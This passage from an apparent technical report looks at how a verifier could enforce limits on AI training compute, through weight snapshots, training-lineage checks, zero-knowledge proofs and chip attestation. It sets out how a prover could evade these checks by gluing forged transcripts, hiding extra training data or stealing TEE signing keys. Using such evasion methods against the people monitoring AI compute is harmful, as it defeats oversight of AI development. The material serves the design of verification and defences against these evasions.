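This covers only the inspections. At 0.1 snapshots a day, each chip records three a month on average, so inspectors collecting the latest month's hashes from each sampled chip would gather about 700,000 a year. Many would come from the same runs, but somebody would still have to match them with transcripts. Owners would have to keep transcripts even for small, permitted runs, because without one a verifier can't tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one. Shavit counts storage, pauses for snapshots and transcript checking as separate costs.

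### The same calculation in 2026

The largest training run of known size is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Some 2026 models have probably used more. To guarantee catching a run of that size, H has to be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips each perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or 2.16 × 10^20 a day, so the second half of the run would occupy 38,600 of an owner's 100,000 chips for 30 days. About five inspections a month would give a 90% chance of detecting it, compared with 244 in the PaLM example.

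Total pause time is harder to limit at this scale if all the chips in a run have to wait whenever one takes a snapshot. Suppose each snapshot takes two seconds. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, 100,000 chips working on one model would stop 10,000 times a day and lose 20,000 seconds, or 23% of their time. With a tenth as many snapshots they would lose 2.3%, but fewer snapshots would carry evidence, and inspections would rise from five a month to 22. For runs this large, the time saved clearly justifies the extra inspections, so a verifier should probably set the snapshot rate much lower than Shavit did.

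The number of inspectors a worldwide scheme would need depends mainly on the threshold. Shavit's 10 million fast chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world had passed half that number. According to Epoch AI estimates in a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the world would have reached Shavit's figure around autumn 2026.

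A scheme with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 230 inspectors now and 600 a year later. At a threshold of 2.5 × 10^26, nine or ten inspectors would be enough for the same chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that compute keeps growing faster than the stock of chips, inspecting for runs at the frontier will get easier while enforcing a fixed limit gets harder.

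Two rivals with different amounts of compute would face different numbers of inspections. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With a world total of 15 million H100 equivalents and the higher threshold, that would mean about 270 inspections a month in the United States and 37 in China. An American government might find it hard to accept seven times as many inspections as its rival, even though both sides would have the same chance of detecting a violation.

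### What the formula assumes

Shavit assumes that training divides perfectly among chips and uses their full speed. This mostly overstates the number of inspections needed, since a real run needs more chips and is easier to find. At 40% utilization, the PaLM run would occupy 2,470 chips for 30 days instead of 988, and the verifier would need 97 inspections a month instead of 244. But the chip speed in his table is for 16-bit numbers. An owner who trained with 8-bit numbers at twice that speed would need half as many chips, and the verifier would need about 490 inspections a month.

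The formula also depends on the firmware finding the weights. Different programs store them in different parts of memory, and *Sentry* (2025), which describes software for hashing models on a GPU, notes that a model's layers can be scattered. Shavit suggests saving the compiled program with each snapshot, so that the verifier can later use the source code to work out where the weights were. Alternatively, a trusted server could approve every program before the chip runs it, much as Apple approves iPhone apps, but owners may find that too intrusive.

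Software can already locate weights when nobody is hiding them. *Gleam* (2026), a system that lets devices on a local network share GPUs, identified more than 93% of the blocks of weights in all but one kind of task. It treats a block of memory as weights only if the contents stay the same until the program releases it. That rule suits a finished model, but training changes the weights at every step, so the rule would miss the weights a verifier most wants to find. An owner could also disguise weights, which is the same unsolved problem that workload certificates face.

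Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, because he saw no straightforward way to tell training from climate modeling and other scientific work, and because he wanted to spare education and small research projects the burden of compliance. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that owners let the verifier monitor, and the verifier would press owners to include more over time. He also suggested recording memory and code on every chip and deciding afterwards which snapshots came from training. Workload classifiers tested since then could help with that decision.

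Even a small exemption leaves room for a large run. If 1% of 15 million H100 equivalents were exempt, those 150,000 could together perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 96 days at 40% utilization. Watching only the best-known companies would not solve this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Exempted chips would need some other restriction, such as a limit on how fast they can exchange data with one another.

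Finally, many existing chips may lack the features the scheme needs. The firmware must be able to interrupt the processor, read its memory and calculate hashes. The chip must also reject firmware that doesn't take snapshots, including older versions the manufacturer has already signed. Shavit suggests permanently attaching chips without these features to a main processor that has them. He warned in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to upgrade or even find. The scheme can reliably detect only training runs that are too large for those chips combined.

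According to the same Epoch AI estimates, Blackwell chips supplied about half the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold by mid-2026. The rest came from older Nvidia chips and other companies' designs, and each design would need its own snapshot firmware. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

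### How close anyone is to building it

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to five years to design and implement. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They think logging would probably be worth trying on existing chips, even if it is more secure on better protected ones.

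Ansari is more cautious, and in April 2026 he grouped the scheme with on-chip FLOP meters as ideas without working prototypes. He rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor continuously.

No complete prototype appears to have been published since then, but researchers have built some of the parts. Sentry calculates hashes of a model in GPU memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, which hashes a model's intermediate states during training. It divides the data into chunks, hashes them in parallel on the GPU and combines the results on the main processor, because hashing everything in sequence would slow training considerably. Both systems work with a cooperative operator, but the random interrupt has to work against an uncooperative one. The interrupt belongs in firmware that only the chip's manufacturer can sign, so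 outside researchers need the manufacturer's help to test the whole scheme on current chips.

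## How can a finished model be tied to the training that produced it?

Weight snapshots lead a verifier to a training transcript, and the verifier then has to find out whether the transcript is true. A transcript describes a chain. Training starts from weights W_0, processes some data and reaches W_1, and continues in this way until it arrives at the finished model, W_T. For each stretch i of the run,

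W_i = R(W_(i−1), D_i, M)

where R is the training procedure, D_i is the data for that stretch and M stands for the settings. To confirm a model's lineage, a verifier has to check where the chain starts, whether each set of weights follows from the one before, and whether the last set belongs to the model the prover presents. A hash of the model settles the last point. The links are harder to check, because re-running all of them costs as much as the original training. A government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all AI developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out. Practical methods therefore check a sample of the links or look for cheaper signs that the links are genuine.

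### Re-running selected steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for a developer to show that he really trained a model, for instance when someone else claims to own it. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights partway through training), along with the settings and a record of the data used between them. The verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, re-runs the training from one to the next, and accepts the link if

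d(W_i, R(W_(i−1), D_i, M)) ≤ δ

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance for the small differences between honest re-runs. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), δ should be larger than the differences that hardware causes but much smaller than the distance between runs with different random choices.

If a tenth of the links are false, re-running 44 random ones finds at least one false link with 99% probability (1 − 0.9^44). But a single false link among 1,000 would probably go undetected, since 44 re-runs have only a 4.4% chance of including it. One can be enough, because a prover could declare a small, harmless run and then use the false link to switch to the weights of a model he trained elsewhere.

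Later researchers found several ways to satisfy the checks with false records. Choi and colleagues describe how an attacker can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model. The attacker can also construct or reorder data so that a correctly executed training step moves the weights in a chosen direction. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses a related weakness. An owner can replace data points in the record with others that produce almost the same update. The tolerance in the checks makes such tricks possible. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that the distance reduces a huge list of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may pass.

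The original goal, proving ownership of a model, was also easier to meet than a regulator's. Someone who steals a model wants to avoid training one, so a proof of ownership works if forging it takes as much compute as training would. A prover subject to a compute rule has plenty of compute and may be willing to use some of it on a forgery.

### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues set themselves this stricter problem, which they call *Proof-of-Training-Data*. The prover again hands over a transcript, but he can no longer choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both follow from a seed:

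s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ ... ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r)

The d's are the items of training data, and r is a 32-bit number the prover may pick, so that he can try several runs. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order. If the prover changes one bit of one document, both change. He can't design data to push the weights toward a target, because he doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on that data.

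The other addition relies on memorization. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts a piece of text, and the loss is lower on text the model has trained on. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an item d by weights W as

m(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

Researchers found that memorization is highest at the checkpoint right after the model has trained on an item and then slowly fades. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint has memorized the data that supposedly produced it. The test needs only forward passes on a sample of the data. With 1% of the data from each stretch of training, the new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, which makes it practical to test every stretch.

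Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion weights. They tried four attacks on GPT-2:

| Attack | What the prover does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the records of two runs, hiding the data behind the second | The weights jump, and memories of earlier data break off |
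| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints, mixed from the two models | The invented checkpoints lack the memorization pattern |
| Subtraction | Claims more data than he used | Too many of the claimed items show no memorization |
| Addition | Trains on extra data without declaring it | Re-running the stretch gives different weights |

Adding undeclared data is the attack that matters most for a compute limit, and the one that memorization tests can't detect, because the verifier doesn't know which extra data to look for. Re-running part of the training did reveal the addition of 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of a different kind. If the prover adds data throughout the run, a few random re-runs should find it. If he adds a lot in one place, the weights change suspiciously fast there. A modest addition in a few places would go undetected. This gap is tolerable for a compute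 limit, since a small amount of hidden data means little hidden compute, but it is more serious for a rule against training on, say, dangerous biological data.

These tests are heuristics, and a new attack might defeat them. Choi and colleagues found that memorization gets clearer as models grow but weakens toward the end of training. Their models were far smaller than those a treaty would cover. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

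Baker and colleagues describe further attacks that use the prover's code. A supposed training program could overwrite the weights with values hidden in the data, and a re-run would reproduce those weights exactly. They suggest that the verifier accept only code with the usual structure of training, run each part in isolation, and replace the prover's backward pass with a trusted one.

### Making re-runs match exactly

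Rounding keeps re-runs from matching bit for bit, so the verifier needs a nonzero tolerance and can't just compare hashes. A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads and combines their results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The differences are tiny at first but can grow, because each training step builds on the last.

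Engineers can force the GPU to add in a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured the slowdown in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, using a model with 7 billion weights trained on eight H100s. Training was 1.6% slower with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower with 4,096 and 8.2% slower with 8,192. Frontier runs often also split single matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a server. For large messages between those GPUs, the available deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64–89%, and the paper proposes writing custom software to avoid this. A fixed order on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same results on another, because chips differ in how they add and round.

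Exact matches also make *optimistic* checking possible, in which a result stands unless somebody challenges it. The trainer and a challenger each run the training and publish a hash of the weights after every step. If their final hashes differ, they compare hashes at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, they need about 17 comparisons to find the first step where they disagree, and a referee re-runs only that step. If their arithmetic did not match exactly, two honest parties would get different hashes from the start.

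Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that optimistic verification, which accepts a claim unless someone successfully challenges it, requires only one honest party among several. But a challenger who repeats the whole training run doubles the compute, and a rival state could repeat it only if the prover shared the code and data. *OVIG* (2026) proposes an optimistic check based on gradients, the corrections calculated at each training step. No method is settled yet, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as an open question which optimistic approach could check training with the least overhead.

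### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The prover translates the calculation into many equations and proves that he knows values that satisfy all of them. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, and the verifier doesn't have to trust any chip manufacturer. Producing the proof takes much longer. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights takes almost 15 minutes. Proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

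Proving a full training run takes even more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that earlier proof methods would multiply the compute needed for training by about 5 × 10^5. At that rate, 10,000 chips that could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 29 days would take about 40,000 years to run and prove it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving how well the finished model performs on a test instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that the paper covered took 131 seconds to prove, however long the training had lasted. The proof can tie a test score to a particular model, which a regulator also needs, but it would be the same whether the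 model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead try to make a proof of the training itself affordable, by checking random samples of it. Their design uses *Merkle trees*, which hash data in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. The root commits the trainer to all the data, and he can later reveal one item out of a million and prove that it belongs there with about 20 hashes. The protocol works as follows:

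1. **Prior commitment.** Before training, the trainer publishes H(H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(W_0) ‖ H(claims)). The specification describes one complete training step and stays private. The claims include public limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. **Genesis proof.** The verifier picks random items from the committed data. The trainer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. He can't prepare for this, because he didn't know which items the verifier would pick.
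3. **Records during training.** At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model and add the roots to a hash chain. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers, so the trainer can't simply invent a run.
4. **Step proofs.** After the verifier has signed the end of the chain, it reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and numbers to check. The trainer recalculates the selected steps and proves that the results match the recorded roots.
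5. **Running counter.** Each step proof also updates the total F and checks it against the limit:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

If a model has 4 × 10^11 weights and processes 1.6 × 10^7 tokens per step, each step adds 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP to the counter, at 6 FLOP per weight per token. With a declared maximum of 10^25 FLOP, the trainer can prove 260,416 steps, and no valid proof exists for the next one. The counter calculates FLOP from the specification and doesn't measure the chips, so its total is right only if the trainer used the declared model, data and number of steps.

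Each of these is fairly easy to check. A larger model has weight tables of the wrong shape, and extra steps show up as extra traffic at the taps. If the trainer used α times as much data as declared, Q random checks detect it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Two checks catch a tenfold excess with 99% probability, but catching a 10% excess with the same probability takes 49 checks. The paper puts the cost of this narrower audit at $15,000–25,000.

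### What the samples can miss

For claims about the rest of the procedure, the verifier has to sample the arithmetic. One recorded result may be a table of 33.6 million numbers. The proof recalculates 4,605 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of the table is wrong, the chance that all 4,605 happen to be correct is

(1 − 0.01)^4605 = e^(−46.3) ≈ 8 × 10^(−21)

which the paper rounds to 10^(−20). This applies to one table with at least 1% of its entries wrong. With 0.1% wrong, the same sample misses the deviation 1% of the time, and with 0.01% wrong, 63% of the time.

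The guarantee for a whole run is much weaker, because the verifier checks only a sample of the steps. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000, it misses all the false ones with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^(−5). But if only one step out of 100,000 is false, the verifier finds it just 1% of the time, and the prover could use that step for a gluing attack, swapping in a model it trained elsewhere. To stop this, the verifier needs either a test that takes little enough compute to run on every step, like those of Choi and colleagues, or a proof that covers every step, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention as an upgrade but don't consider ready.

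Proving many full training steps would also cost more than the authors' suggested mix of checks. That mix costs $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget, but includes only ten full steps. The authors estimate that proving one full step of a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. At that rate, a thousand full steps would cost $14 million.

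They expect training overhead of 2–10%, mostly from forcing the GPUs to add in a fixed order. Only the overhead from fixed-order addition is based on a measured training run, which used a model about 58 times smaller. They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special chips. Nobody has built the system to test either estimate. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. Their first goal is a model with a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

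Baker and colleagues' older estimate, a factor of 5 × 10^5, is for proving all of the training. The newer estimate of 2–10% assumes that the verifier only samples the training, and it excludes the overhead of the proofs. Most of the reduction comes from sampling, which cuts the work of proving a step about 82,000-fold.

The design also covers only "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which activate a few of their parts at a time, such as the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training across several sites, and the taps can't capture traffic between GPUs inside a server. According to the paper, the design could be extended to these cases without being replaced, but a verifier would need several of these extensions at once to get a proof for a typical frontier model today.

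Honest trainers would sometimes fail a check too, because chips occasionally make silent errors, and a single error looks exactly like deliberate tampering. The authors expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size.

### Runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof covers only the run it describes. Suppose a prover has 30,000 of the chips from the earlier example. He declares a run on 10,000 of them, lets the verifier install taps there, and proves that the run stayed within 10^25 FLOP. In the same 29 days, the other 20,000 chips can put 2 × 10^25 FLOP into a second model. Every proof about the declared run is still valid, because none of the equations refers to the other chips. The prover could also use the same 10,000 chips for a new run the following month, and the FLOP count for that run would start at zero.

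To limit undeclared work as well, the verifier has to compare the computation in the proven runs with the total on the chips' counters, as in Scher and Thiergart's compute budget. This gives the prover a reason to exaggerate his declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that he might claim to have run the same job several times, or declare code full of useless calculations that he never carried out. A verifier can look for duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to spot.

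Baker and colleagues also list a requirement that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history. The requirement wouldn't prevent a secret training run, but the model's owner couldn't then offer it to millions of users from monitored data centers without declaring a training history for it.

### Attested training records

A TEE could produce a lineage record without re-running anything. An attested training program would hash the weights it starts with, the data it reads and the weights it ends with, and the chip would sign the result for each stretch of training:

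A_i = Sign(H(program), H(W_(i−1)), root(D_i), H(W_i), FLOP_i, nonce)

The records form a chain because the final hash in one must equal the starting hash in the next. They can cover every step, so a single swapped model would break the chain. The program can use reinforcement learning or a mixture of experts, since nobody has to translate it into equations. Xia and colleagues note that TEEs are also fast.

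All the conditions for an attested meter also apply here. Large runs are harder still because each of the thousands of machines handles only part of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues considered using GPU-based TEEs to hash the traffic inside a server, but found that Nvidia's current confidential mode offers neither the interface nor the speed this requires.

The methods also differ in how they can be forged. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a false history without doing any training. A forged transcript has to pass re-runs and memorization tests, and a forged zero-knowledge proof would require breaking the cryptography or going undetected in the sampled checks. Attested records are therefore probably the most practical choice where the verifier trusts the manufacturer and the operator has little chance to attack the chips. If the parties are rival states, the verifier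 would also want to re-run some of the attested steps.

### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Most models are fine-tuned before release. Fine-tuning extends the chain, so the hash of its starting weights must match the final hash of an earlier, verified run. This check replaces the test for random starting weights, which a fine-tuned model can't pass. For low-rank fine-tuning, zero-knowledge proofs are slow but already feasible. At four minutes a step, one GPU could prove 1,000 steps in less than three days. But the proof shows only what the fine-tuning changed. If the prover started from a downloaded model whose developer never published a transcript, verifiers can't trace the model's training back past the download.

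Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. It takes almost no compute, and a verifier can check it by repeating the calculation. However, the verifier needs a complete chain for each original model. A merge also looks just like the invented checkpoints in an interpolation attack, because both are produced by mixing sets of weights rather than by a training step. An honest merge would therefore fail the memorization test unless the prover declared it as a separate kind of link.

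In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. The student can start from random weights and have a flawless chain of its own. Suppose it takes 10^24 FLOP to train and learns from a teacher that took 10^26. The student's counter correctly shows 10^24, and the memorization tests confirm that it trained on the declared text, but neither reveals where that text came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers show where a sample of their data came from, which for synthetic data means providing the program that generated it. For a distilled model, that program includes the teacher, so the verifier would need the teacher's lineage too.

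## How long can a chip's signature be trusted in its owner's hands?

Attested training records and on-chip counters both depend on a secret key inside hardware that the prover owns. Anyone who copies the key can sign anything, and the verifier can't tell the forged signature from the chip's. A prover subject to a compute rule may hold the chips for years, in his own building and with his own technicians.

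Confidential computing offers little protection against such an owner because, as Asad and colleagues note for AMD, it assumes the host won't physically attack the hardware. Nvidia's threat model is somewhat broader. Gu and colleagues include an attacker who removes GPUs or intercepts traffic between them and the main processor, but exclude one who opens the chip's package to probe the connections inside. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) observes that cloud companies risk their reputations by attacking their customers' machines, but that an attestation report contains no evidence that the machine is somewhere such attacks are prevented. A state or company evading a compute limit would be attacking its own machines, and would have the time, equipment and motive to do so.

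### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Earlier research had put the cost of intercepting a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Other groups published similar physical attacks, and two attacks on AMD processors need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes one, BadFuse, and *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes the other. The table includes SGX, Intel's older TEE for single applications.

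| Attack | Published | Products | Cost or access | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $50 device | Exposes SGX signing keys |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Yields a signing key for false SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Yields Intel signing keys |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | First processors with AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Yields the root secret behind AMD's signing keys |
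| Mior | September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Allows false reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Allows false TDX reports |

The Intel machines in the TEE.fail experiments had the highest trust rating and every security update installed. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues obtained a key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which is less serious for attestation than obtaining the processor's own key. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer while the AI workload ran without TEE protection. A compute meter in the workload's virtual machine would have been unprotected too, so the operator could have changed its total. They didn't claim to have extracted a key from a GPU.

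Less is known about physical attacks on GPUs themselves. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes a researcher's claim that she burned fuses Nvidia had locked on a mining card, which uses the same silicon as the A100. She says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board she used. The chip is two generations older than Blackwell and she was trying to unlock disabled memory, so the result is little evidence about the security of attestation keys. It is relevant to designs that store licenses or settings in fuses, which assume that only authorized firmware can burn those fuses.

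Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigations for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves its earlier position unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that an update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. Intel says a feature of its newer server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises anyone relying on attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected. This advice is useful to a cloud customer choosing a host, but a verifier under a compute rule can't choose a different host.

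### What a stolen key does to the record

Once the owner has a key, he can sign false reports for every later period. He fills in the expected sequence number, a plausible count and the verifier's latest challenge, which proves only that someone with the key signed recently.

The number of keys the owner needs depends on what the verifier checks. If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, one key can cover a whole data center. If it keeps a register of machines, the owner needs the key of every machine whose report he wants to falsify. Ten thousand GPUs, at eight per server, would make 1,250 machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online post by a developer of TEE systems, puts the time for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. Copying all 1,250 keys would then take one technician about 312 hours, or eight working weeks,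 plus the time to open each server and fit the device. Petrie relied on the cost of repeating physical attacks across thousands of chips, but that cost looks low for the keys in these server processors.

A counter inside the GPU, with its own key, would probably be harder to attack. GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that probing the memory is likely to destroy the chip.

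The owner may also be able to change reports the chip has already signed. Suppose a chip signs one report a day, and the owner stores 30 of them for an inspector to collect at the end of the month. On day 20 he copies the chip's signing key. He can now change report 5, recalculate the hashes in all the reports after it, and sign them again. The new hash chain is as consistent as the old one, and the inspector has no earlier copy to compare it with.

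*External anchoring* closes this gap by storing the hash of each new report somewhere the owner can't change it, such as with the verifier or in a public log. If the verifier received the hash of report 19 on day 19, it can detect any later change to the first 19 reports. Anchoring takes very little data, because a data center can combine the reports of all its chips in a Merkle tree and send only the 32-byte root. Sending a root every hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year and means the owner can rewrite at most an hour's reports without detection.

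*Forward-secure logging* protects old entries even when the chip can't send hashes out regularly. The chip replaces its key after every report and erases the old one:

k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

tag_i = MAC(k_i, R_i)

R_i is the report for period i, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function that produces a short tag only someone with the key can calculate. An owner who extracts k_20 can calculate k_21 and all later keys, but he can't reverse the hash to find k_19, so reports 1 to 19 stay protected. He can still delete the most recent of those reports, so the verifier has to know how many to expect.

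A verifier who holds k_1 can both check and forge every tag, which makes the log poor evidence in a dispute between states. Forward-secure signatures avoid this by letting anyone check a report with a public key that stays the same. The private key changes each period, and nobody can derive an earlier private key from a later one.

AMD's signing keys also form a hash chain, but in the opposite direction. As Shen and Qin explain, the processor derives the secrets for older firmware by hashing those for newer firmware. Old, vulnerable firmware therefore can't produce the keys for newer versions, but someone who steals a current secret can calculate the older ones. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret at the top of the chain, so they could sign reports for any firmware version.

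Any permanent secret in a chip creates a similar problem for forward-secure logs. The chip has to start the log with a fresh random key, and it uses its permanent key to certify that key as its own. Anyone who stole the permanent key could certify a different starting key and forge a complete alternative log. To prevent this, the verifier needs to record the original starting key before the chip goes into service.

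Neither technique shows that a report was true when the chip signed it. A chip's signature is good evidence only up to the last inspection that found the hardware untouched. If an inspection on March 1 finds the hardware intact and another on June 1 finds signs of tampering, the verifier can rely on reports anchored before March 1. The verifier has to discard later reports, even though their signatures are valid, because the owner may have copied the key on March 2.

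### Revoked keys and changed firmware

When a manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers then reject the key's signatures. But nothing alerts the manufacturer when a key is copied. The verifier could instead reject all reports from a vulnerable product, which for TEE.fail would mean every TDX processor since Intel's fourth-generation Xeon, according to the developer's post. After a revocation, the verifier also can't trust the reports signed since the chip last passed inspection. If that was 30 days ago, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example have had time to finish a 10^25 FLOP run.

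After a suspected theft, a machine needs a new identity. The post describes an Intel scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. Intel had not released the tools when the post appeared. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organizations endorse machines in a similar way across different makes of TEE. Under a compute rule, an inspector could put little trust in an operator's endorsement of its own machines, so the inspector would have to witness the reset and sign the endorsement.

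Legitimate firmware updates interrupt the record. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released on December 2, 2025, for a flaw that takes physical access to exploit. A two-month training run that began that November would still have been running when the fixes came out. New firmware has a different hash and, on AMD's processors, a new signing key. To keep the chain of reports intact, the last report under the old firmware should include the hash of the new version. The first report under the new firmware should include the hash of that last report and continue from the same count.

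The verifier also needs a rule for machines that haven't updated. Gloria Z thinks auditors should consider old versions insecure as soon as a patch exists. For a large run, that could mean stopping thousands of chips at once. A grace period of three days would disrupt the operator less, but the same 10,000 chips could perform up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, about a quarter of a 10^25 limit. Fixes may also arrive late or not at all. AMD told Shen and Qin that it didn't need to act on their extraction of the root secret, because the extraction depended on a flaw the company had already disclosed.

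### Who made the key

A verifier who trusts the owner's seals and locks still has to trust the manufacturer. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept. Whoever can certify a new key can, in principle, sign a report for any software without a chip.

The developer's post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that the American government could secretly compel them to hand these over. The post offers no evidence that this has happened, but a rival state could refuse to accept the chips' reports without proof. If China had to accept reports from American data centers that use American chips, it would depend on companies that the American government can pressure. The United States would have the same objection to Chinese chips in Chinese data centers.

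Someone with the manufacturer's keys could also frame a chip's owner by signing a false report that the chip exceeded its limit. If the owner had already anchored a different report for that period, the verifier would have two validly signed reports with contradictory counts. The verifier would know that something was wrong, but couldn't tell from the signatures which count was true.

Allies have similar doubts. European cloud providers want to use confidential computing to reduce their dependence on foreign powers. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies trust in the hardware manufacturer as the core issue, and better protocols don't remove the need for that trust.

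### Ways to rely less on the key

Tamper-evident packaging reveals when the owner has physically accessed the hardware. Inspectors seal the equipment and later check a random sample, whose size they choose with the same kind of calculation as for weight snapshots. The seals must cover the whole server. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that its device can be installed in minutes. If the device were then removed, an inspector who examined only the processor might find nothing wrong. Sealing whole servers makes maintenance awkward, since memory modules fail and technicians have to replace them. Somebody the verifier trusts would need to watch each repair, in person or on camera.

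Requiring several signatures can reduce dependence on one manufacturer. For example, each server could contain a security chip from each side, and a report would be valid only if both chips signed it. Each chip must read the meter independently, or one would just be signing the other's reading. Requiring both signatures makes it hard for either manufacturer to forge a report alone. It helps less against the owner, who has physical access to both chips, and recent attacks have affected both Intel and AMD.

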